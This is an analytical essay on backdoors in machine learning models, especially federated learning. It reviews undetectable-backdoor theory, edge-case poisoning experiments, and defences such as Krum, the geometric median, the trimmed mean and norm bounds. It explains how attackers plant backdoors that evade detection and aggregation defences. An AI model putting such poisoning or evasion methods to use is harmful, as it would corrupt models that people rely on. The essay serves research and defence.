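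A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all the clauses at once. The reduction turns any such problem into a network. For each variable, the network receives a number $x_k$, with 1 for true and 0 for false. With $\sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$, it computes $\sigma(2x_k - 1)$, which is 1 if the variable is true, and $\sigma(1 - 2x_k)$, which is 1 if it is false. The value of a clause is the sum of its three terms, capped at 1. For $m$ clauses with values $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the output is

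$$f(x) = \sigma\big(c_1 + \dots + c_m - (m - 1)\big).$$

For the two clauses "A or B or C" and "not A or not B or not C", the input (1, 0, 1) gives both clauses the value 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. At (1, 1, 1), the second clause has the value 0, so the output is 1 − 1 = 0. The reduction also works for inputs between 0 and 1. If the output is positive at such an input, rounding every number to 0 or 1 does not lower the output, and the rounded input satisfies all the clauses.

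The function $g$ is zero everywhere, so the network differs from $g$ somewhere exactly when the clauses have a solution. A method that could quickly check any network for such differences could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT problem.

This result is about the hardest cases, and many other cases can still be easy. For example, half of all whole numbers are even and so have 2 as a factor, but nobody knows a fast way to factor the product of two large primes on an ordinary computer. The hard cases in Proposition 1 are networks built to encode a difficult logical formula. A network that learned to recognise digits from examples, with a backdoor added by further training, may be nothing like them.

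Proposition 1 also does not address the problem a defender faces with a trained model, which is to distinguish planted errors from ordinary ones. The digit classifier in the paper's own experiments had an accuracy of 88% before any attack, so it already mislabeled about 12% of test images. A defender with the correct labels could prove that the classifier differed from them by finding a single mistake, but this would not show whether it had a backdoor. The proposition does not depend on the target inputs being rare, either.

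### Proposition 2 and a mistake in its proof

Proposition 2 does concern rarity. Wang and colleagues claim that, if inputs are uniformly distributed over $[0,1]^n$, two simple networks can differ only in an extremely small region, so that a search using gradients will almost certainly miss it. Their two networks depend only on the mean $\bar{x}$ of the $n$ coordinates:

$$f(x) = \max(\bar{x} - 1,\, 0), \qquad g(x) = \max(\bar{x} - \tfrac{1}{2},\, 0).$$

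The mean can never exceed 1, so $f$ is zero everywhere. The function $g$ is positive wherever the mean exceeds 1/2. According to the proof in the July 2020 preprint, the region where the mean is at least 1/2 has measure at most $e^{-n/2}$.

The two networks in fact differ on half of all inputs. Replacing every coordinate $x_i$ by $1 - x_i$ turns each input with a mean above 1/2 into one with a mean below 1/2, and the uniform distribution gives both kinds equal probability. A defender who compares the networks on ten random inputs will miss the difference only about once in a thousand tries.

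The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average strays from its expected value. For uniform coordinates the expected value is 1/2, and

$$P\big(\bar{x} - \tfrac{1}{2} \ge t\big) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

A threshold of 1/2 means that $t = 0$, which gives the useless bound of 1. The figure $e^{-n/2}$ comes from using $t = 1/2$, as if the expected value were zero. The published version of *Attack of the Tails* replaces "exponentially low" measure in the preprint's proposition with "vanishingly small", and has the proof in an appendix. The networks in the preprint would not satisfy the milder wording either, since one half is not vanishingly small.

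A higher threshold repairs the argument. Let $g(x) = \max(\bar{x} - 3/4,\, 0)$. Now $t = 1/4$, and the region where the networks differ has measure at most $e^{-n/8}$. For 28 by 28 pixel images such as MNIST digits, $n = 784$ and the bound is $e^{-98}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. A defender who tried a billion random images every second for a century would have less than one chance in $10^{24}$ of hitting the region. Gradients would not help the defender find it, because both networks are constantly zero outside it, so their gradients there are zero too.

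A defender could still find the difference at once by trying a plain white image, which has a mean of 1 and so lies in the region. The attacker can prevent this by secretly choosing at random, for each pixel, whether brightness or darkness counts towards the mean. Any particular image then falls in the region with probability at most $e^{-n/8}$. Failed attempts all return zero, so they do not help the defender choose the next image, and the probability that any of $q$ attempts succeeds is at most $q\,e^{-n/8}$.

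With this change, the result covers every search that uses only the network's outputs and gradients at chosen inputs. It does not cover a defender who reads the weights, because the network has a single neuron and the signs of its weights show which pixels must be bright and which must be dark.

The result also depends on the uniform distribution, and a reviewer asked how strong that assumption is. Under it, a typical image looks like television static, unlike real data. The digit images in the experiments had an average brightness of about 0.13 because they show light strokes on a black background. Dark ink on white paper would average about 0.87, which is above the threshold of 3/4. A region that random images almost never fall in may therefore contain many of the images that people submit. The authors replied that Proposition 1 covers non-uniform data. It holds for any data distribution,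 but it concerns the worst case, so it cannot show that a backdoor on rare natural inputs is hard to find.

An edge-case attacker could not use a region as small as $10^{-43}$, because no user would ever submit an input from it. If one submitted input in a million is a target, a defender who looks at three million has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The hard part is noticing that the model has mislabeled it, which requires checking millions of labels or knowing which ones to check.

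### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

In the repaired example, the backdoor could be detected from the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can prevent this for some kinds of model. The paper describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can slightly alter any application so that the model will approve it, perhaps by changing the last few digits of the amount. It can then sell this service to applicants.

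"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) defines a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains the model and produces a key, and the second uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the model's answer changes. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, which rules out trying every possible key. Under black-box undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the answers, while under white-box undetectability the tester also has the complete model, including its weights. These terms describe what the defender can see, whereas in federated learning they usually describe what the attacker can control.

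Goldwasser and colleagues show how to give any model a backdoor that is undetectable to a black-box tester, who can query the model but not see its weights. The method uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm trains the model honestly, then adds a signature check. If the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the firm chose. Otherwise it gives its original answer. To find even one input where the backdoored model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Seeing examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help the tester make new ones. The backdoor can also survive further training by gradient descent. The guarantee does not cover a tester who examines the weights, where the signature check might be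 visible.

The white-box construction works for a narrower class of models. In Random Fourier Features, the trainer first draws a large set of random features and then fits a simple classifier to them. The dishonest firm follows this method on the customer's data, except that it draws the features from a distribution that hides a secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction changes the answer. To distinguish these features from honest ones, a tester would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is hard if certain lattice problems are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

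They also connect backdoors and adversarial examples in the opposite direction from Theorem 1. Suppose a training method produced models without adversarial examples but allowed an undetectable backdoor. A dishonest trainer could use the backdoor to make a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish this model from a robust one.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the inputs affected by any backdoor of this kind must be rare (of vanishing density in the data), because the backdoored model must be as accurate as an honest one. Their setting is otherwise quite different from an edge-case attack. Their attacker alters inputs when the model is in use and controls all of training, including the random numbers, whereas a client in federated learning contributes one update among many and cannot choose the server's initial weights. The white-box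 construction also covers much simpler networks than the deep ones in common use. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data could produce a white-box undetectable backdoor, because existing defences can find traces of poisoning in the way a model represents its training examples. Their statement that detecting backdoors is "impossible" should therefore mean that no efficient test catches every backdoor, which leaves open whether a test could catch an edge-case backdoor planted by data poisoning.

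Since detection can fail, they also considered remedies that do not need it. A firm could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training method with random numbers it did not choose. In federated learning this would not stop data poisoning, because a client who runs the standard software on mislabelled photographs could give the same proof. Another remedy adds random noise to each input to disrupt the attacker's small alteration. The defender must know roughly how large the alteration is, and the noise would do little against an edge-case attack, because the attacker has not altered the input.

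These results assume that the defender has limited computing power. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) instead treated detection as a statistical problem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They proved that universal detection is impossible for a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's method, unless the set of possible data values is very small. The sets of possible images and sentences are far too large to meet this condition. The theorem does not rule out detection by a defender who knows something more specific, such as which input they have to judge.

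### Detecting a backdoor from a single input

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) gave the defender both the model and one input. The defender only has to decide whether this input activates a backdoor, not whether the model contains one somewhere. The paper calls the activating input the trigger, but it is a complete input and not a pattern added to one, so it corresponds to the target input of an edge-case attack.

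They define the problem as a game over a class of functions $F$ that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance draws a target input $x^*$ from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on $x^*$, but it may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
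4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

The defender sees the whole function and can draw more inputs from the distribution. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The attacker's main disadvantage is that he does not choose the target.

Christiano and colleagues show that this handicap is essential. Consider functions that answer 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew $x^*$ from the start, he could let the original function answer 1 on $x^*$ and the backdoored function answer 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would receive a function with its 1 at a random place, together with a random input on which it almost certainly does not matter to him which case he is in: 

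the function answers 0 there either way. The two cases look exactly alike, so he can only guess.

When chance picks the target, the defender's prospects depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If this number is $d$, the best probability of winning that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is

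$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can become almost certain of winning as the inputs grow longer if and only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than $1/d$.

The defender tries to relearn the original function. He draws random inputs, labels them with the function he has received, and uses them to predict the answer on the input he is checking. If $\varepsilon$ is small, his sample will probably contain no inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the original, so the prediction reflects the original. He repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the result differs from the received function's answer. Christiano and colleagues adapted the voting method from earlier work on data poisoning.

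The attacker's best reply uses $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. He makes them equally likely and flips the answer only on the target. Nobody can then infer the correct answer on the target from the answers on the other inputs, and a random input triggers the backdoor with probability only $1/d$.

A smaller backdoor is therefore easier to detect in this game, although it was harder to find in Proposition 2. This is because relearning works only if the defender's sample misses the backdoor, whereas random search has to hit it.

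The guarantee is weak for large neural networks, because their VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. The CIFAR-10 network in *Attack of the Tails* has about nine million weights, so the theorem would guarantee little unless the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in nine million. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since networks often learn well from far fewer examples than they have weights. In federated learning, the server would also need a representative sample of inputs, though the sample would not need correct labels.

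With limited computing power, the defender can still win for any class of functions that he can learn efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that he cannot win for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Their attacker uses a function whose answers look random, so the defender cannot infer the correct answer on the target from the answers on other inputs. The attacker changes the answer on the target and then obfuscates the program, rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently extract the change from the code. It is unclear whether trained classifiers resemble such programs, just as it is unclear whether they resemble the hard cases of 3-SAT.

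Decision trees show that detection can be easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer. If inputs are uniformly random, each check halves the share of inputs that remain. Suppose the original and backdoored trees disagree on $x^*$, which the original answers after $a$ checks and the backdoored tree after $b$. They then disagree on every input that has the same values for all the checked bits, which is a share of at least $2^{-(a+b)}$. If the backdoor affects at most one input in a million, $a + b$ must be at least 20. A small tree answers most random inputs after a few checks, so $a$ is probably small and $b$ has to be large. The defender can therefore count the checks and reject inputs that need too many. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defence for polynomial-size trees needs only the time it takes to evaluate one tree.

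These defences depend on a handicap that an edge-case attacker avoids by choosing rare inputs as his targets. In the decision tree, he could pick an input that the original tree already answered after many questions, so a long path would not be evidence of a backdoor. A defender who rejected all long paths would also reject rare inputs that the tree classifies correctly. Relearning has a similar problem, because a predictor may have a very low average error rate and still be wrong on every Southwest plane if such planes make up one input in a million.

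## What the 2020 experiments found, and what the defences cost honest users

Wang and colleagues tested edge-case attacks by simulating federated learning on five tasks, one for each of their edge-case sets. They started each task from a partly trained model and tracked its accuracy on the main task. They also tracked the attack success rate, which is the share of target inputs that the model labelled as the attacker intended.

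### Five tasks and one recurring attacker

| Task | Model | Clients | Clients per round | Accuracy at the start | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG-9 | 200 | 10 | 77.68% | Southwest planes as "truck" |
| EMNIST digits | LeNet | 3,383 | 30 | 88% | Swedish sevens as "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-11 | 1,000 | 10 | 69.02% | People in Cretan dress as a randomly drawn class |
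| Sentiment140 tweets | LSTM | 1,948 | 10 | 75% | Praise for Yorgos Lanthimos as "negative" |
| Next word on Reddit | LSTM | 80,000 | 100 or 10 | 18.86% | Unflattering endings for sentences about Athens |

The VGG models and LeNet classify images, and an LSTM processes text one word at a time. All are small by 2026 standards.

For the CIFAR-10 task, the researchers shrank their 245 photographs of Southwest planes to 32 by 32 pixels and set 49 aside for testing. They added copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which turned the 196 training photographs into 784 images and the 49 test photographs into 196. Because they split the photographs before rotating them, no plane appeared in both sets, but they still measured the success rate on only 49 different photographs.

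The 2020 experiments split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images unevenly among 200 clients, about 250 each on average, so that one client might have many cats and another many ships. The server picked ten clients a round, and the attacker was one of them in every tenth round. In the data-poisoning version, the attacker trained for two passes on a mix of mislabelled planes and ordinary images, just as the honest clients trained for two passes on their own data. Over 500 rounds, the attacker took part 50 times and sent about 1% of the updates. This attack is slower than model replacement, which could plant a backdoor in a single round.

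The other edge-case sets were also small. In the digit task, the attacker mixed 66 Swedish sevens with 100 ordinary digits. The researchers collected 320 tweets about Lanthimos and kept 120 for testing. They report downloading 167 photographs of Cretan costume but put only 67 in the training set and 33 in the test set, without explaining what happened to the rest. For the Reddit task, they inserted a sentence about Athens 100 times into the attacker's text and tested the model on the same data. That test shows whether the model could reproduce a sentence from its training data, but not whether the backdoor would carry over to a new sentence about Athens.

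*Attack of the Tails* gives the number of Reddit clients in a round as 100 in the main text and 10 in the appendix. The difference affects how many accounts the attacker needs. If the server picks clients at random and gets one of the attacker's accounts every ten rounds, then with 10 clients a round he controls about 1% of the users, or 800 accounts. With 100 a round, he would need only about 80, although averaging would also dilute each of his updates ten times as much. The appendix describes its additional Reddit tests as having 10 clients a round, so the smaller figure is probably right for those.

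According to the paper, the attacks work if 0.5% to 1% of clients are malicious. The attacker had a larger share in the ImageNet test, taking part in every fourth round and so sending about 2.5% of the updates. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues varied the attacker's participation from every round to every hundredth round. In a separate test, the attacker controlled between 0.5% and 5% of the clients, and the server selected clients at random. The attack was slower when the attacker participated less often, but they report that the model still gradually learned the backdoor if training ran long enough. In this simulation, 0.5% of the clients is a single client, so Sun and colleagues' doubt about how many devices an attacker would need in a real system still applies.

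### Four replacements for the average

Besides norm clipping and weak noise, the researchers tested robust aggregation, which replaces plain averaging with a rule that gives outlying updates less influence. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, had proved that a single dishonest participant can dictate the result of any weighted average. They proposed a rule called Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. (Computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way at all.) With $n$ updates, of which up to $f$ may be malicious, the server gives each update the score

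$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server then applies the single update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates. *PIRATE* (2019) describes it as an interpolation between Krum and averaging. In the edge-case experiments, it kept $n - f$ updates, so it discarded only $f$, the number of attackers it was meant to tolerate.

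*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) uses the geometric median, the point $z$ that minimises the weighted sum of distances $\sum_k \alpha_k \|z - w_k\|$ to the clients' models $w_k$. Because the distances are not squared, a distant model influences the result no more than a nearby one of the same weight. The paper's method, RFA, approximates this point through repeated secure averaging, which takes about three times as much communication as plain averaging. The server therefore doesn't need access to individual updates, which Krum requires.

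The trimmed mean treats each weight separately. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) defines it as the average of the values that remain after the server drops a share $\beta$ of them from each end.

The earlier one-weight example shows how these rules handle a crude attack. Suppose nine honest clients send −0.05, −0.04, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and the attacker sends +3.00.

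| Rule | Change to the weight |
|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.301 |
| Krum, with $f = 1$ | −0.01 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping nine updates | +0.001 |
| Geometric median | between 0 and +0.01 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 10% at each end | +0.0075 |

All four rules remove almost all of the attacker's influence because his value is so far from the others. An attacker who keeps his update small is harder to exclude.

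### Which attacks got through

Wang and colleagues tested all three versions of the attack against the defences, with the attacker taking part in every tenth round. The table shows their conclusions for the plane photographs and the tweets.

| Defence | Data poisoning, photographs | Data poisoning, tweets | Projection | Projection with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Not tested |
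| Multi-Krum | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Geometric median | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Norm clipping | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the photograph experiments, data poisoning usually produced updates far from the others, and both Krum and Multi-Krum rejected them. In the tweet experiments, the attacker's updates were apparently close enough for Multi-Krum to accept but too far for Krum, which keeps only one update. The paper acknowledges this weakness in the attack and suggests that a better choice of poisoned data might overcome it.

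Projection keeps the attacker's model close to the global one, which can work very well against Krum, as an invented example shows. Suppose nine honest clients send updates of length 1, all at right angles to one another, as might roughly happen if their data were very different. The squared distance between any two of these updates is 2. The attacker sends an update of length 0.5 at right angles to all of them, so its squared distance to each is only 1.25. With $f = 1$, Krum scores each update by adding up its seven smallest squared distances to the others, and selects the update with the lowest score. The attacker scores 8.75 and each honest client scores 13.25, so Krum selects the attacker's update.

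When Krum selects the attacker's update, that update becomes the whole change to the model, with no honest updates to dilute it. Wang and colleagues therefore saw no need to test scaling against Krum, and they found that Krum could even strengthen the attack. In an earlier study of a different attack, Bhagoji and colleagues found that Krum selected the one malicious client out of ten in 26 of 40 rounds.

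This is consistent with the guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues proved. Their proof assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same distribution and that their updates vary little compared with the size of the average update. In federated learning, the first assumption usually fails. The second fails near convergence, where the average update shrinks towards zero while clients' updates still differ.

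The guarantee for the geometric median also leaves room for a backdoor. If attackers have a share $\theta$ of the total weight, with $\theta < 1/2$, the exact median $\hat{z}$ satisfies

$$\|\hat{z} - z\| \le \frac{2(1 - \theta)}{1 - 2\theta} \, \max_{k \text{ honest}} \|w_k - z\|$$

for any point $z$. With one attacker among ten equally weighted clients, the factor is 2.25. Taking $z$ to be the old global model, the new one can be up to 2.25 times as far from it as the most distant honest model. This prevents an attacker from wrecking the model in one step, but he can still make a small change each time the server selects him. Wang and colleagues explain the success of data poisoning against both the median and norm clipping in this way.

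The projected attack succeeded after some trial and error. In the CIFAR-10 task, the distance that worked against norm clipping failed against Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median, so the researchers chose smaller distances for those. They could rerun the simulation until the attack succeeded, whereas a real attacker may not know which defence the server uses and may get few attempts. The results therefore show what a well-informed attacker can do. Oddly, the geometric median stopped the first projected version but not data poisoning, which has no limit on distance, and the paper does not explain why.

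The researchers also chose how strong to make the defences. They set the norm-clipping bound at 2 for CIFAR-10 and EMNIST and at 1.5 for the tweets. They reported that stricter bounds lowered both the attack success rate and the main-task accuracy, and sometimes kept the model from converging. For EMNIST, they therefore tuned the defences so that the model reached about 90% accuracy within 500 rounds. Their results apply to bounds that let the model learn the main task at roughly its normal speed, and a server operator willing to accept slower or worse training could have resisted the attack better.

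Weak noise involved the same trade-off. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Attack of the Tails* was surprised that it did so little and asked whether the researchers had set it correctly. They answered that a high level of noise stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy too much.

Another reviewer asked why the researchers had not tested the trimmed mean, so they added a test on the Southwest planes in which the server dropped 10% of the values. The attack took about 1,500 rounds to reach a success rate of 35%, roughly three times as long as in their other tests. They concluded that the trimmed mean resisted the attack better than Krum or the geometric median, but that the attack still inserted the backdoor. The main text of the published paper does not include this result.

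It should have been included, since it was the best result for any of the aggregation rules. It also shows how loosely the researchers used the word "succeeds", for which they set no threshold. At a 35% success rate, about two-thirds of the target planes do not receive the attacker's label. That rate would be enough for some attackers, but the backdoor is much weaker than one that works nearly every time.

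There is a theoretical reason not to expect complete protection from the trimmed mean. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proved that its error is at most of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is the share of malicious participants, $m$ the number of participants and $n$ the number of examples each one holds. Adding participants shrinks the second term but not the first. The result also concerns the error of the model as a whole, and a small overall error can still include a wrong answer on every Southwest plane.

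All these results come from a single research team, which repeated each of the main defence tests three times. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later reviewed backdoor research in federated learning and found that evaluation settings varied widely between studies, and that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated their reported success. This is a reason to trust large differences, such as Krum's opposite results for data poisoning and projection, more than exact success rates, though it doesn't prove that the edge-case results are wrong.

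### Honest examples and larger models

In the tests where honest clients held correctly labelled target inputs, their share of these inputs was either 50% or 90%. Wang and colleagues still considered the attack "relatively strong" at 50%. A reviewer found this surprising, because these inputs then had as many correct labels as wrong ones, and wondered whether the result was due to how the images were spread among clients.

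It probably does, at least in part. In the CIFAR-10 version, the server picked each honest client about once every twenty rounds, while the attacker took part once every ten. Five honest clients held 20 correctly labelled images of Southwest planes each, which together matched the attacker's 100 mislabelled ones. But in ten rounds the server would pick only two or three of those five clients, so training would include about 50 correctly labelled images and 100 mislabelled ones.

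If the honest clients instead held 180 of the 200 images, they would train on about 90 planes in ten rounds, against the attacker's 20. A backdoor would be much less likely to succeed on a common kind of input, and more likely to succeed on a truly rare one. If one photograph in 100,000 showed a Southwest plane and each honest client held 250 photographs, there would be only about a one-in-four chance that any of the roughly 100 honest updates in ten rounds was trained on such a plane. The 50% test was therefore harder for the attacker than many real edge cases would be.

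The paper describes the Reddit version differently. The researchers wrote flattering versions of the Athens sentences and spread 40,000 or 72,000 copies among the 80,000 users. A phrase that half the users have typed is not rare, so these tests are closer to a backdoor on a common input.

Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the model. For CIFAR-10, they halved and doubled the width of VGG-9's convolutional layers. Because the number of weights grows with the square of the width, the three networks had roughly 2.3, 9 and 37 million weights. The backdoor was easier to plant in wider networks. For the tweets, they used LSTMs whose word representations and hidden layers had 25, 50, 100 or 200 dimensions. The backdoor was easy to plant at 100 dimensions or more and harder below that.

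Larger models were more vulnerable in these experiments. The researchers had expected this because large networks can fit even randomly labelled data, so they have room to learn a few wrong answers as well as the right ones. Using a smaller model is a poor defence because it also lowers main-task accuracy. The experiments cover too small a range of model sizes to predict how well edge-case attacks would work on models with billions of weights, but the trend gives no reason to think that size alone would protect them.

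### What happens to honest clients with unusual data

Wang and colleagues tested whether Krum and Multi-Krum also exclude honest clients with unusual data. They divided the Southwest images between the attacker and ten of the 200 honest clients, then counted how often each client's update passed the defence while the attacker was poisoning his own data.

Krum never selected an update from any of the ten honest clients. Picking one of each round's ten clients at random would have chosen them about 25 times in total if the test ran for 500 rounds, like most of the paper's CIFAR-10 tests. Multi-Krum sometimes accepted their updates, but only when several of these clients took part in the same round, because it rejects too few updates per round to exclude them all.

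This is fairly strong evidence that Krum shut these clients out, but it does not establish that the rarity of their images was the reason. These clients had the Southwest planes in addition to their CIFAR-10 images, so they probably also had more data than average. The preprint of *Attack of the Tails* shows that clients with more data tend to move further from the global model, which by itself makes Krum less likely to select them. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving some clients the same number of additional, ordinary photographs, but they report no such test.

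Weak noise also harmed unusual data, although the server excluded nobody. Adding more noise weakened the backdoor, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes, which the backdoor targeted, by more than it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a whole.

In the last experiment, the researchers tried to measure the unfairness directly. They split CIFAR-10 at random among 91 honest clients (the preprint says 90), all of whom took part in every round. One of them, Client 0, also had 588 correctly labelled images of WOW Airlines planes. An attacker with mislabelled Southwest planes poisoned his data for 50 consecutive rounds. The measure of fairness was the accuracy parity ratio,

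$$\frac{\min_i p_i}{\max_i p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the model's accuracy on the data of client $i$. The ratio is 1 if the model is equally accurate for every client, and 0 if it gets everything wrong for one of them. Suppose, for example, that the best-served client has an accuracy of 80% and the model is right on only 40% of Client 0's images because it misreads most WOW planes. The ratio is then 0.5.

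With Krum, the backdoor's success rate stayed low, but the model misclassified the WOW planes and the ratio was low. Without a defence, the ratio was higher, but the attacker succeeded. Wang and colleagues attributed the low ratio under Krum to its rejection of Client 0 for being too different from the others, and concluded that there is a trade-off between robustness and fairness.

Krum, however, applied only one of the 92 updates in each round, or 50 in the whole experiment. Even if it had picked clients at random, it would have had a 58% chance of never picking Client 0, so the model might have failed on WOW planes whether or not Krum disfavoured unusual data. Client 0 also had about twice as many images as the other clients, which could again explain part of the result. A defence that discards fewer updates might be much less unfair, but this experiment did not test one.

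The ratio also leaves out the people the attack harms, because it covers only the clients' data and no honest client in this experiment held pictures of Southwest planes. The undefended model could therefore score as fairer while labelling those planes as trucks, an error it had learned from the attacker. The alternative for users was a defended model that failed on WOW planes because it had not learned from Client 0.

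## Why limits on update size fail for rare inputs, 2021 to 2025

By 2020, two results on norm bounds, which limit the size of client updates, were in conflict. Sun and colleagues had stopped a backdoor with a modest bound, but the backdoors in *Attack of the Tails* got past a similar one. The number of clients could not explain the difference, because both teams had used the same number in their digit experiments. In *RoFL*, first posted in 2021 and revised in 2023, Hidde Lycklama, Lukas Burkhalter and colleagues at ETH Zurich traced the conflict to the inputs each team had attacked.

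### Common and rare targets

Lycklama and colleagues describe a dataset as a few large groups of similar examples and a long tail of small groups, such as cars photographed from unusual angles. A prototypical target is an input from a large group, and a tail target is one from a small group. Sun and colleagues had attacked prototypical targets, ordinary sevens, while Wang and colleagues had attacked tail targets.

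To compare the two kinds of target under the same conditions, Lycklama and colleagues reused targets from the earlier papers.

| Task | Prototypical target | Tail target |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3,383 clients, 30 a round | Sevens by 30 of the writers, as "1" (310 images) | Swedish sevens, as "1" (660 images) |
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients, 40 a round | Green cars, as "bird" (30 images) | Southwest planes, as "truck" (784 images) |

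Green cars are a doubtful choice of prototypical target because they make up only 30 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 0.06%. They may still behave like a common target, since they resemble the many other cars in the data, but the researchers assigned the categories by judgment, as Wang and colleagues had done. The digit comparison is clearer because honest clients certainly hold many ordinary sevens.

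The attacker could poison his data or use one of three model-poisoning methods designed to work under norm bounds. The first was the projection method from the 2020 experiments. The second changed only weights that honest clients seldom change, and the third simulated what honest clients would do in later rounds and planned for it.

Honest updates shrink as the model converges, so a fixed bound gradually becomes too loose. The researchers therefore set the bound at 1.5 times the median norm of the current updates, which an attacker with a few clients can hardly influence. This gave bounds between 0.24 and 0.86 for the digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 for CIFAR-10. An operator can't copy a bound from one system to another. The bound of 3 that worked for Sun and colleagues would have been more than three times too loose for the digits here, although both studies used digits from the same writers.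 The clients of Sun and colleagues trained with a learning rate ten times higher, which probably made their updates larger.

### Attacks in one round and in many

Without a limit on update size, a single attacker who took part in one round could plant a backdoor on the common targets by scaling up their update. Fixed limits of 4 for the digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 prevented this for all three methods of model poisoning.

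One attacker took part in every round, supplying 3.3% of the updates for the digits and 2.5% for CIFAR-10. Without a bound on update size, he kept the success rate on common targets above 95% for the digits and 80% for CIFAR-10. A bound of 1 for the digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 stopped him with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. Much tighter bounds, of 0.1 for the digits and 1 for CIFAR-10, slowed training because they also shrank honest updates.

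The rare targets gave different results when the bound was 1.5 times the median.

| Attack | Common target | Rare target |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no bound | Succeeds, but almost disappears within a few rounds | Succeeds, and lasts at least 200 rounds on the digits |
| One round, with the bound | Fails | Fails |
| Every round, with the bound | Success rate stays below 10% | Reaches 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on CIFAR-10 |

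A norm bound thus stops an attack on a rare target if the attacker has only one round, but only delays it if the attacker can take part in many. The long delay on CIFAR-10 may be partly because the server applied only a hundredth of each client's update to that model, compared with a thirtieth for the digit model.

Data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies bad data but otherwise follows the protocol, also worked against the rare targets, with a success rate within 50% of that of model poisoning. A server that limits the size of updates can stop an attacker from enlarging his update, but an attacker using this method has little need to do so.

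Limits on update size also fail to protect common inputs if the attacker controls enough clients. On the digits, the attack's success rate was close to zero when the attacker controlled up to 6.6% of the clients in each round, but it exceeded 50% at 26.7%. On CIFAR-10, it exceeded 50% only when the attacker controlled half of the clients. An attacker therefore needs fewer clients to target rare inputs than common ones.

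### Making a common input rare

The comparison between green cars and Southwest planes leaves several explanations open, because the attacker had 30 images of the cars and 784 of the planes and wanted a different wrong label for each. Lycklama and colleagues therefore also tested adding a small pixel pattern to the common targets. This kept the objects in the images the same, but no honest client had images with the pattern.

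The attack now succeeded despite the bound. The researchers reported that the backdoor's success rate rose by more than 85% for the digits and 25% for CIFAR-10. These are presumably percentage points, since the unmodified targets had success rates below 10%. The researchers concluded that adding a trigger to an input moves it into a new, rare group, so attacks that work on naturally rare inputs also work on it.

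This is the best evidence in the paper that rarity matters, because only the inputs change while the task and the bound stay the same. It is not conclusive, because a fixed pattern is also unusually simple for a model to learn, which could make the attack easier however rare the pattern is. The effect was also much smaller on CIFAR-10, where data poisoning with a pixel pattern had failed completely for Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Rarity probably helps a backdoor survive, but the attacker still has to train the model to detect what is unusual about the input.

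The researchers also tried images of random noise, which no honest client would hold. With the bound in place, an attacker who took part in every round made the model learn them almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds. After a single attack without the bound, the noise backdoor lasted for many rounds. Backdoors lasted longer when their targets were further from the honest clients' data.

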